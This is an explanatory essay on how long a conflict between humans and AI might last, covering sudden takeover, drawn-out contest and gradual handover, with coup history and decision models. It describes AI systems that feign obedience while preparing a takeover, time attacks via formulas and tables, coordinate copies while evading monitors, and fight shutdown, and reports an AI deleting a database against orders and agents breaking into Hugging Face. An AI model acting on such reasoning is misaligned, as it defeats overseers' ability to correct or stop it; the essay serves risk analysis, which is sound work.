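# Would a Conflict Between Humans and AI Be Long or Short?

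## Three ways humans could lose control of AI

A conflict between people and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be over in a day or last for years, or there might be no fight because people had already handed over control. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have not settled which is most likely. Nobody has seen such a conflict, so they rely on arguments, models, historical comparisons, exercises and a few real incidents in which AI systems did things their developers had not intended. The length matters because only earlier precautions would help against an AI that wins within days, while a long struggle would leave time to cut power, rebuild and bargain.

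All three outcomes involve *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to them. Experts define the threshold differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it broadly, so that people have lost control once they cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, loss of control has arguably happened already, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Their example is a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

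Other definitions are much narrower. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts, loss of control means that people have "no clear path to regaining control." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as a situation in which regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. The newer definition therefore also covers a struggle that people eventually win, but with terrible losses. Stix and colleagues make a similar distinction between "bounded" events, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses, and "strict" ones, which are permanent, as human extinction would be.

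A *rogue AI* is an AI system, or many copies of one, that acts outside human control and against what its operators want. Journalists use the phrase more loosely. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) applies it to any AI that has gone beyond the task it was given. Both usages depend on what the system does, so neither requires it to feel anything.

Most of these systems are AI agents, which carry out plans of many steps rather than just answering a question as a chatbot does. They run programs, use websites and sometimes pass parts of the job to other agents. Each agent runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that developers set through training. Anyone with that file and enough *compute*, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI systems run, can start another copy. Ten thousand agents may therefore be copies of one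 model, and deleting one leaves the rest running. But every copy needs chips, and the chips need electricity and a building to house them, so people can look for the hardware and switch it off.

### Takeover, contest and handover

In a *sudden takeover*, AI seizes power within hours to weeks, before people can organise resistance. In a November 2026 podcast interview, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, described how one might start. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) retells his scenario, in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of it and copies itself to outside machines. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and then overthrow the US government.

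In a *drawn-out contest*, open conflict lasts months or years, neither side can defeat the other, and no settlement holds. Suppose rogue agents occupy a few data centres and thousands of rented servers in many countries. Governments cut the power to every site they can find. The agents lose machines, move to others, and keep disrupting ports and payment systems. People cannot locate every copy, but the agents still depend on power stations and chip factories that people run.

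Detailed accounts of this kind are scarce. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction and one in large-scale war. These counts are weak evidence about what would really happen, because the method favours extinction scenarios, whose cost, they note, is unusually easy to calculate. The counts do show how little work there is on the middle of the range.

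The remaining path is *gradual handover*, in which humans lose control without a battle, through many voluntary transfers of work and decisions to AI. One of several examples in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is investors who lose control without anyone seizing anything from them. They still own shares in ever more profitable companies and still give instructions, but the advisers around them steer every choice and persuade them that they are having an effect.

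Whether an estimate of "loss of control" includes this last path depends on who made it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts both humans passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The 2026 safety report treats the two separately, and its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. A low probability of one kind does not mean the other is unlikely.

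Whether a conflict would be a sudden takeover or a drawn-out contest depends largely on whether one side has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning one large enough to let it dominate the world if it chooses to. The advantage needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who expect such an advantage think it would arise. In their view, AI systems take over the work of AI research, so whoever is ahead improves faster and the gap widens. The leader then applies that research capacity to weapons, cyberattacks and industrial production, until it can disable every opponent easily and at little risk. The people who make this argument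 mostly have in mind a country that keeps its AI obedient. Much of it would also apply to an AI that nobody controls, though such an AI would have to hold on to its chips and power while the gap was widening.

### Three clocks

People often ask how fast an AI takeover would be without saying what they are timing. There are at least three candidates:

- **Preparation:** the time an AI spends gathering access, copies, money or human helpers before it does anything openly hostile.
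- **Open fighting:** the time from the first hostile move to the last.
- **Irreversibility:** the time until the *point of no return*, the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome, whether or not they have noticed.

Humans could lose the chance to prevent an AI takeover well before it happens. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* describes a superhuman AI that is still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to make its goals match human intentions, rival developers are about to finish and release their own versions, and there is too little time to talk them out of it. In Kokotajlo's view, humans have already lost at that point, "even if it takes years to actually conquer the world." The fighting in this scenario is long, but it begins after the outcome is fixed. Another of his scenarios requires no powerful AI. Tools that are good only at persuasion make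 public debate so tribal that no government takes the risk seriously, and the chance to act passes before any AI holds power.

Christiano's 2019 essay describes the opposite case. Armies, police forces and ministries automate over many years, and each step looks sensible. Then military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. They panic and try to respond, but their response has to pass through the same automated systems and may fail for the same reason. The crisis could be over almost as soon as it starts. People may have lost control long before the order, at some unremarkable moment when they could no longer have run those institutions themselves.

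So neither a long war nor a quiet decade would prove that people could still keep control of AI. The point of no return is also a simplification. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose their influence over the future across several years, and that this may have begun already. A gradual handover would normally happen this way, so any single date for the point of no return would be a little arbitrary.

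Christiano thinks the scenario that Häggström summarises might play out within the next 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast of how soon it could happen, not of how long each step would last or how much people could resist along the way.

### How the debate developed

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included a slow ending in his 2002 classification of threats to humanity's future, in which evolutionary development wears away human potential or core values over what may be a relatively long time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had more influence on how people pictured the danger. It introduced to the debate the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and the image of a single system pulling far ahead of everyone else.

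By 2019 that image was familiar enough for Christiano to call it a stereotype. He thought a powerful AI that surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms humanity was "probably not what failure will look like." He expected society to deploy AI widely first. Then either human reasoning would slowly matter less and less, or systems that everyone had come to depend on would suddenly fail in a cascade. The cascade would be as abrupt as the takeover in the older story, but it would follow years of ordinary use. Kokotajlo argued in the same year that even fairly slow progress could give one side a decisive advantage.

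Later writers developed the slow version into a theory. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken economies and political institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The best-known name for the slow handover comes from the title of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The criticism is fair, because a war, a crash or a political backlash could interrupt a slow handover and might turn it into a fight.

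Christiano's position shows how much depends on the pace of progress. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He puts the risk of an actual AI takeover next year lower, at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). These estimates depart less from his earlier view than they seem to, because he wrote in 2019 that if progress were fast enough, his expectations would move towards the caricature, since AI would have no time to spread through society first.

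The debate has mostly been between people who expect a sudden end and people who expect a slow one without fighting. They rarely discuss a long, open conflict.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still the broadest expert assessment, finds experts divided on loss of control. Some find the scenarios implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction plausible. The report concludes that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remain "unusually ambiguous." Losing control would require three things at once: AI systems capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February, the report found that systems showed early signs of the necessary capability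 but fell well short of it. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves elsewhere, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

Some of that was out of date within months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up, found in its preliminary report that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Olivia Le Poidevin. The panel also found that systems may soon do work that takes a person days or weeks. In July, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published by the panel, reports that co-chair Yoshua Bengio said a misaligned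 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

Forecasts differ widely. Veiga reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents could be capable of seizing the internet within 6 to 12 months. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story by Ortutay and Chan (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would race past every human expert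 before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. These are personal judgments, and no track record exists for events of this kind.

None of the forecasts establishes how long a conflict would last once it began. A reasonable starting rule is that a conflict will be long if neither side can defeat the other and at least one will not accept a deal. If an AI can disable every government within a week, or if people can switch off every machine it runs on, the fighting will be short. If neither can do that, the two sides may still stop once both prefer a deal to more fighting. The rule does not apply to a gradual handover of control, which involves no fighting, and the expected length of a war can change while it is going on. A side that cannot win in March may be able to by September if its abilities keep doubling, which gives an opponent who foresees this a reason to attack in April.

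## Sudden takeover, and whether an AI would strike early or wait

The length of the fighting depends heavily on when the AI makes its first hostile move. An AI that attacks before it is ready may lose quickly or start a long war, while one that waits until it is almost certain to succeed may win before most people know there is a conflict.

The usual argument that the conflict would be short begins with an AI preparing in secret. An AI whose goals conflict with its developer's does its assigned work well, because the developer would retrain or switch off a system that looked suspicious. As people come to trust it, companies let it write their code and run their servers, and armed forces let it plan operations and eventually control weapons. Once copies of the AI hold enough of these positions, they all act at once. By the time people understand what is happening, they no longer have a working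 chain of command.

Any of these steps could fail, and the writers who defend the argument make quite different assumptions to get through them.

### How capable would the AI have to be?

Holden Karnofsky assumes the least, because the AIs he considers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, are no cleverer than skilled people. He supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do almost any job a person can do remotely, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. The computers that trained the system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, until there were billions.

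Karnofsky assumes that these AIs coordinate against humanity, because he wants to show only that they could win if they did. His argument is also more about who would win than how fast. The AIs would first need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers and factories without people shutting them down. It might grow dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. That sounds like a stand-off that could last for years.

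Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume a far more capable AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against a top chess engine, where an onlooker can be sure the engine will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is limited because chess players start with equal pieces and know all the rules, whereas an AI would start without an army and would run on machines that people own.

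Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and much of Yudkowsky's writing assume some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes. Anyone who accepts this assumption will expect a short conflict. Carlsmith suspects that many people who dismiss the danger of takeover do so because they doubt AIs will become that capable.

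AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes the hidden preparation in the most detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a system called Agent-4 and by September 2027 is running 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The copies collectively understand that their goals differ from the company's, but Agent-4 does not try to escape its data centre. While it appears obedient, OpenBrain gives it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

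In the ending of AI 2027 where the company OpenBrain keeps racing, AI is widely used and has too much influence over the US government for the government to shut it down. The country builds robots quickly, and once there are enough to reduce the AI's need for human labour, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. The takeover involves a great deal of preparation and almost no fighting. The scenario depends on one company being well ahead and on AI progressing from superhuman programming in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 acknowledges substantial uncertainty about that pace.

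### Why human coups are usually over in days

People sometimes seize whole countries with a few hundred soldiers, so a sudden takeover has precedents. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to overthrow a national leader. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. Most attempts were bloodless. Powell and Thyne still update the data and announced substantial revisions in August 2026, so the totals will change.

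The 2011 article does not measure how long attempts last, but a seven-day test would make little sense if most were still undecided after a week. Three famous attempts failed quickly. The July 1944 plot against Hitler began to fail on its first afternoon. Junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936 held out for about four days, and Soviet hardliners removed Gorbachev from power for three days in August 1991.

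The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which helps explain why coups are so fast. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that people in such a game base their choices on what they think everyone else will do. Older theories treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Singh's book, *Seizing power*, draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000.

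An officer who backs the losing side in a coup may be imprisoned or executed. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that officers in Ghana told Singh their own politics had little to do with their choice. They thought about their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, and chose the side more likely to win. So if plotters can persuade enough officers that the coup has already succeeded, the rest join and it does succeed. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that this also explains the low casualties, since officers do not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or have them fire on comrades.

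Later data fit this account reasonably well. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, studied 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, using a stricter test of success that required ten days in power. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and other officers in 29%. Senior plotters are better placed to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded, as Singh's theory requires. But they may also command more troops, so the gap cannot show that beliefs mattered more than force.

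Loyalty can also outweigh soldiers' expectations about who will win. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and offers other cases that fit Singh's theory less well. In Germany, both plotters and loyalists thought that soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he was alive. In Tokyo, some senior officers sympathized with the rebels until the emperor, whom Japanese officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station, which should have helped them according to Singh's theory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

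### Would the same logic apply to AI?

The comparison with a human coup would apply best where people still do the fighting and do not realise what they are fighting for. Plotters and loyalists in a human coup both want to govern the country, not ruin it, and the losers can usually surrender or flee. An officer who believes that an AI will kill or permanently subjugate everyone has little reason to join it, however likely it is to win. The AI would have to conceal its role, act through a human leader or make promises that its helpers believed. If it could not, nobody would rush to join the winning side, and resistance could continue as long as people had the means.

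Coup data also cover only insiders. Powell and Thyne excluded 153 candidate events from their dataset because they were rebel or insurgent fighting. An AI that already runs parts of an army is in a position similar to a plotting general's, but a rogue AI on rented servers is more like an insurgency, and the coup record gives no reason to expect a quick result from an insurgency. Even a coup by insiders can lead to a long conflict. Powell and Thyne link a 1975 coup in Bangladesh to 25 years of violence.

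The comparison changes again if AI replaces the soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Developers could also build systems with secret loyalties that go undetected in security tests and carry over into later generations of AI. Or a few executives and officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and hack into military machines.

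Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields, which is well beyond the AI that existed when it published its report. The dangers from loyal systems also depend on governments and armies having deployed them widely. But the plotters would not need to control every unit. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

A machine built to obey one person doesn't need to guess what other machines will do, so a coup using such machines could be faster than a human one. It could also be harder to reverse, because AI could do the work of anyone who went on strike. If the AI was only pretending to be loyal, Forethought thinks the coup might succeed for a while until the AI seized power for itself. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. This would bring back some of the uncertainty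 that human plotters face, because one supplier's machines might not join another's.

### When waiting pays

Even if an AI could win quickly, it would still have to decide whether and when to try. Carlsmith lists what must be true before a takeover attempt is rational. The AI has to be able to plan, act on its plans and stick to them, and its search for plans has to include takeover. It also has to care about results in the world over a long enough period. An assistant that cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. If takeover became faster, more AIs would have a reason to consider it.

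The decision itself depends on five things in Carlsmith's framework:

- how much the AI values its best peaceful alternative
- how much it would value the world it ended up controlling
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it

Carlsmith assumes that the AI roughly weighs outcomes by their probability. Let *S* be the value of success after subtracting its dislike of the methods, *F* the value of failure and *B* the value of the best peaceful alternative. If success is worth more to the AI than failure, it should attack only when its chance of winning is higher than

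(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0, and peaceful work 80. The AI should then attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. If people are about to delete it, peaceful work is worth no more than failure, so the threshold falls to zero and the AI should attack at almost any odds. A harsher penalty for failure raises the threshold. If failure is worth −100 and peaceful work is still worth 80, the threshold is 90%.

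The classic argument is most fragile here. If a takeover is nearly certain to succeed and has no downside for the AI, even a slight preference for power is enough reason to attempt one. Otherwise, the decision depends on details such as what would be left to rule. Carlsmith compares an AI that can win only by wrecking everything to someone who would enjoy being given a flourishing kingdom but can take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

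The formula applies to an AI that must choose today, but one that is growing stronger can also wait. Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning now, and its chance of losing halves every month. It cares only about winning eventually, but each month it waits, people may delete or replace it. It should keep waiting as long as the improvement in its odds outweighs that risk.

| Chance of removal each month | Months it should wait | Chance of winning when it attacks |
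|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5 | 98% |
| 10% | 2 | 88% |
| 30% | 1 | 75% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |

The starting figures are invented, and slower growth would give different waiting times. They illustrate why a secure AI should wait until it is almost sure to win, after which the open conflict would probably be short. An insecure AI should accept much worse odds. If it loses, the conflict may still be short, because people may switch it off the same day. A long conflict is most likely when an attack partly succeeds, leaving the AI with enough machines to survive and people with enough to resist.

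An AI might strike sooner if its developer were about to replace it with a model that has other goals, if investigators were close to finding out what it wants, or if a competing AI were catching up. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, which would leave an AI much less time to wait. It also refers to the other ending of AI 2027, in which Agent-4 waits too long and OpenBrain discovers that it is misaligned and shuts it down.

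Human plotters are not this careful. Officers outside the political elite made about 60% of the coup attempts that Albrecht and colleagues recorded, and fewer than a third of those succeeded. Some of these officers may have misjudged their chances, and others may have expected arrest if they did nothing. An AI might judge its chances better, but it could also expect to be shut down if it did nothing.

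### A threshold for fighting back

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates how much reward an AI should be willing to give up to escape the threat of shutdown. The AI earns one unit of reward at each time step. While it obeys, there is a probability *p* at each step that people shut it down, which ends its rewards. It can instead "confront" them, which means losing *C* units of reward once but being safe from shutdown forever. A discount factor, γ, measures the AI's patience. At γ = 0.99, a reward one step later is worth 99% as much as a reward now.

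If the AI never confronts people, its expected total reward is 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If it does so at once, it gives up that step's reward, pays *C* and collects γ / (1 − γ) from then on. Confrontation is worthwhile when *C* is below

*C*\* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, obedience is worth about 50.25 units and safety is worth 99. It should therefore fight if fighting would reduce its reward by less than 48.75 units, or nearly 49 steps of reward. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, should fight only if the loss would be less than about 3.74 units.

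Those cases differ in both patience and risk. With γ held at 0.99, the formula gives a maximum cost of about 8 units at a 0.1% risk of shutdown and about 90 at a 10% risk. A greater threat of shutdown therefore gives a patient AI more reason to fight. Precautions that increase this threat might also raise the cost of an attack or make it less likely to work, but cost and shutdown risk are separate in the model.

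Saklakov's model also assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the AI's losses from it never change. If so, the AI should attack immediately or never, but Saklakov acknowledges that an AI able to grow stronger would face a more complex choice. The model therefore supports the claim that fear of shutdown encourages an attack, but it can't be used to estimate how long the fighting would last, because it treats victory as a single step.

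Saklakov claims more broadly that almost any AI whose goals do not include human welfare would want to remove the threat of shutdown. This claim relies on mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad challenges on several grounds in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. One of Saklakov's own examples is also an exception. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk of shutdown, the AI is slightly better off obeying, even when confrontation carries no penalty.

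In the last part of the model, people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down before it can attack. Trust can last if the AI would lose by fighting. If it would gain or break even, people who know this should shut it down, and the AI should expect them to. This reasoning requires each side to know the other's incentives. Real developers would be guessing, and the AI might be too, so fear could start a fight that neither side would have chosen with better information. The losses from violence might instead lead them to bargain, as Matthew Barnett argued in a reply to Carlsmith.

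### What could spoil the plan

Barnett also thinks it is a basic mistake to talk about "the AI" staging a coup, because a billion copies of a future model would be separate actors. They would have to organise themselves, avoid detection and then hold on to power, all of which human plotters find difficult.

The usual reply is that copies of an AI have advantages no group of officers ever had. They run on the same weights, so they probably have very similar values, and whoever controls their training can change all of them at once. AI 2027 describes copies that do not mind being shut down individually, while the group tries to survive. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents suggests that this kind of cooperation is possible. These advantages do not guarantee good timing, because copies that agree about rebelling might still see different information, and they would have to settle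 on a moment without alerting whoever monitors their messages.

Large numbers of copies also make secrecy harder. If each of 300,000 copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance per day of acting too soon, there would be a 26% chance on any given day that at least one did. But copies of one model would not be fully independent, and people might mistake a single odd incident for an ordinary fault. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind and doubts that they would make the world stop using AI.

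An AI also couldn't rehearse a takeover in the real world. It could test parts of a plan in simulation, but the outcome would depend on how actual governments and armies reacted, and it would see that only once. A plan with ten essential steps, each independently 95% likely to work, has about a 60% chance of succeeding. A capable AI would presumably look for a plan with fewer essential steps, or with a backup for each. It might also do what Agent-4 does and gain power through ordinary useful work, where most steps are real, legal and easy to abandon. Gaining power this way takes time, so it is a poor option for an AI that expects to be deleted soon.

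An AI could also be wrong about its chances, though Carlsmith assumes its estimate is reasonably accurate. If it believed it had a 98% chance of success when the true figure was 60%, it would attack expecting a quick victory and might get a long war it had not prepared for.

People might also see the attack coming. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he notes that civil wars and revolutions also give warning and still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance to win together. People who had been ignoring the danger could unite against it just as suddenly, but whether they would depends on how clear the warning was. In AI 2027, tools that read Agent-4's internal activity raise the alarm when it considers deceiving the company, but they also raise false alarms. Worried researchers assemble a good case but have no conclusive proof, and colleagues reply that Agent-4 can surely do little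 harm in a secure data centre with another AI watching it.

A convincing warning helps most if people can act on it immediately. Officials in the scenario have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, which would be useful in the first hour. Months of public argument about whether to use the system could be worse than no warning, because the AI would still be running and would learn that it had little time left.

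## Gradual handover and the growth of human dependence on AI

An emergency shutdown helps only if people can manage without the systems they switch off. In a gradual handover, managing without them becomes harder every year, even if no AI plans this or wants power. Eventually, people can't take back the work they have given to AI without seriously harming themselves.

### Why institutions need people

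*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, gives the fullest account of how this could happen. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting, boycotting and striking, but mainly because these institutions cannot function without people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

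In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Companies and students also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes people easier to replace. Pay might rise for a while, but that would be poor evidence that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

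Governments have similar reasons to look after people. They benefit from educating workers they can tax, and they rely on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and his co-authors point to *rentier states*, countries that live on oil or similar income and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for surveillance and fighting, would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant. The comparison does not prove that this would happen. Norway found a great deal of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, although it was already a stable one and still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

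The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that badly harmed a community have tended to disappear when it failed, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep such ideas in circulation without much human help. AI can also offer people endless patience and affection, which gives them private reasons to let it into their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects these habits to the economy. If people working with AI produce more, they may outcompete people working alone, even when their work reflects values that people alone would not have expressed.

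Each of these changes can speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that lead to laws and attitudes favouring more automation. Even a sensible remedy can backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely for money on a government that no longer needs them.

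All of these links are plausible, but *Gradual Disempowerment* does not measure how strong they are or estimate how long the whole process would take. The paper distinguishes a mild outcome, in which people are rich but have less and less influence, from a severe one, in which they struggle to afford food or land. The mild outcome could last a long time without leading to the severe one.

### Measurable goals and correlated failures

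Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two failures, the first of which could lead to the second. The first arises because developers can train AI by trial and error on anything they can measure quickly, such as profits or reported crimes, but cannot easily do so on what people really want, such as lasting prosperity or safe streets. An AI that helps the police reduce complaints might prevent crime, but it might also hide evidence and discourage people from complaining. As it gets better at reducing complaints, it finds more ways to do so without making anyone safer.

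People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But in time the system would become too complex for them to correct without more AI, which would also have measurable goals. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, during which informed observers would honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.

The other failure Christiano describes involves AI systems that seek influence. Like an AI secretly preparing a takeover, such a system would do good work to win trust. Training would therefore keep it, and tests might not distinguish it from a system that just does its job. Christiano finds it very plausible that such systems would appear by default, but he doesn't know how common they would be. They would be useful for years, though now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company runs off with its customers' money. If people were good at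 stopping these relatively small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that could warn them.

The danger at this stage is a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time. Backups protect people only if the systems fail for different reasons. Suppose three systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If their faults are unrelated, all three will fail together about once in a million weeks. If they run on the same model and share one flaw, all three could fail together once in 100 weeks.

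Christiano gives two other reasons why systems might fail together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could put many of them in conditions they never met in training, and each failure would make conditions worse for the rest. Influence-seeking systems would also have less reason to behave once society could no longer recover from a breakdown, and they could all reach that conclusion without communicating.

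The economic and political argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on AI having hidden aims. Better ways of detecting such aims would therefore reduce the danger of Christiano's second failure but do little to stop people from losing their jobs, their bargaining power and eventually their influence.

### Why the final conflict could be short

A handover may never lead to violence. If it does, perhaps because people try to take back control, they will already have given away much of what they would fight with. People without jobs can't strike, and any response has to go through the same automated systems, as in Christiano's story of the ignored military order. Ministers might not even be able to find out which of those systems still work. An AI planning a coup would normally have to gain this power in secret, but here people would have handed it over openly, over many years and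 for good reasons.

That is why a handover lasting 20 years could end in an afternoon. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a correlated failure unless they had first made a large and probably expensive effort to rely less on fragile machines.

In a single day, humans could lose their last chance to regain control, and years of disorder could follow as AI systems fought one another with help from human supporters. Systems that fail at the same time would not necessarily cooperate afterwards, and many might still need people to repair them. Christiano also thinks many people would sympathise with the AIs.

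### A power grid that nobody can run by hand

An example shows when dependence becomes difficult to reverse. Suppose a national grid company puts AI in charge of balancing electricity supply and demand. At first, 400 people could still do the job by hand, and the company would need 150 of them in an emergency. The company stops training operators, and each year 8% of those who remain retire or lose the skill. Meanwhile, the AI connects millions of batteries and solar panels that nobody has managed by hand, so the number of people needed in an emergency rises by 5% a year.

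| Years since the handover | People who can run the grid | People needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 400 | 150 |
| 4 | 287 | 182 |
| 7 | 223 | 211 |
| 8 | 205 | 222 |
| 12 | 147 | 269 |

With these invented numbers, the company no longer has enough operators after about seven and a half years. But if training takes three years, it has to resume after about four and a half, when the company still has some 90 more operators than it needs. The grid may be more reliable than ever by then, so a manager who asks for a training budget will have little evidence of a problem. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this "capability masking," in which the immediate, visible savings from replacing workers hide the loss of the skills that keep complex systems running.

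Even after 12 years, the company could reverse the handover if the AI kept the power on while new operators learned the job. That would take time and money, but few people would suffer. In a conflict, though, nobody could count on the AI's help during the three years of training. The company would have only 147 of the 269 people it needs, and the public would endure blackouts while the others trained. Reversal therefore becomes impractical after about seven and a half years in a conflict, but in peacetime perhaps only when nobody is left who can teach the job.

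*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats people's loss of influence as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not always lead to permanent loss. The grid company could have its staff run the network by hand for a few days each year, or keep some regions able to operate without the AI. Both precautions cost money, and a competitor that skipped them would look more efficient until something went wrong.

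### How much work AI already does

AI companies have handed over more of their own work to AI than most other companies have. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

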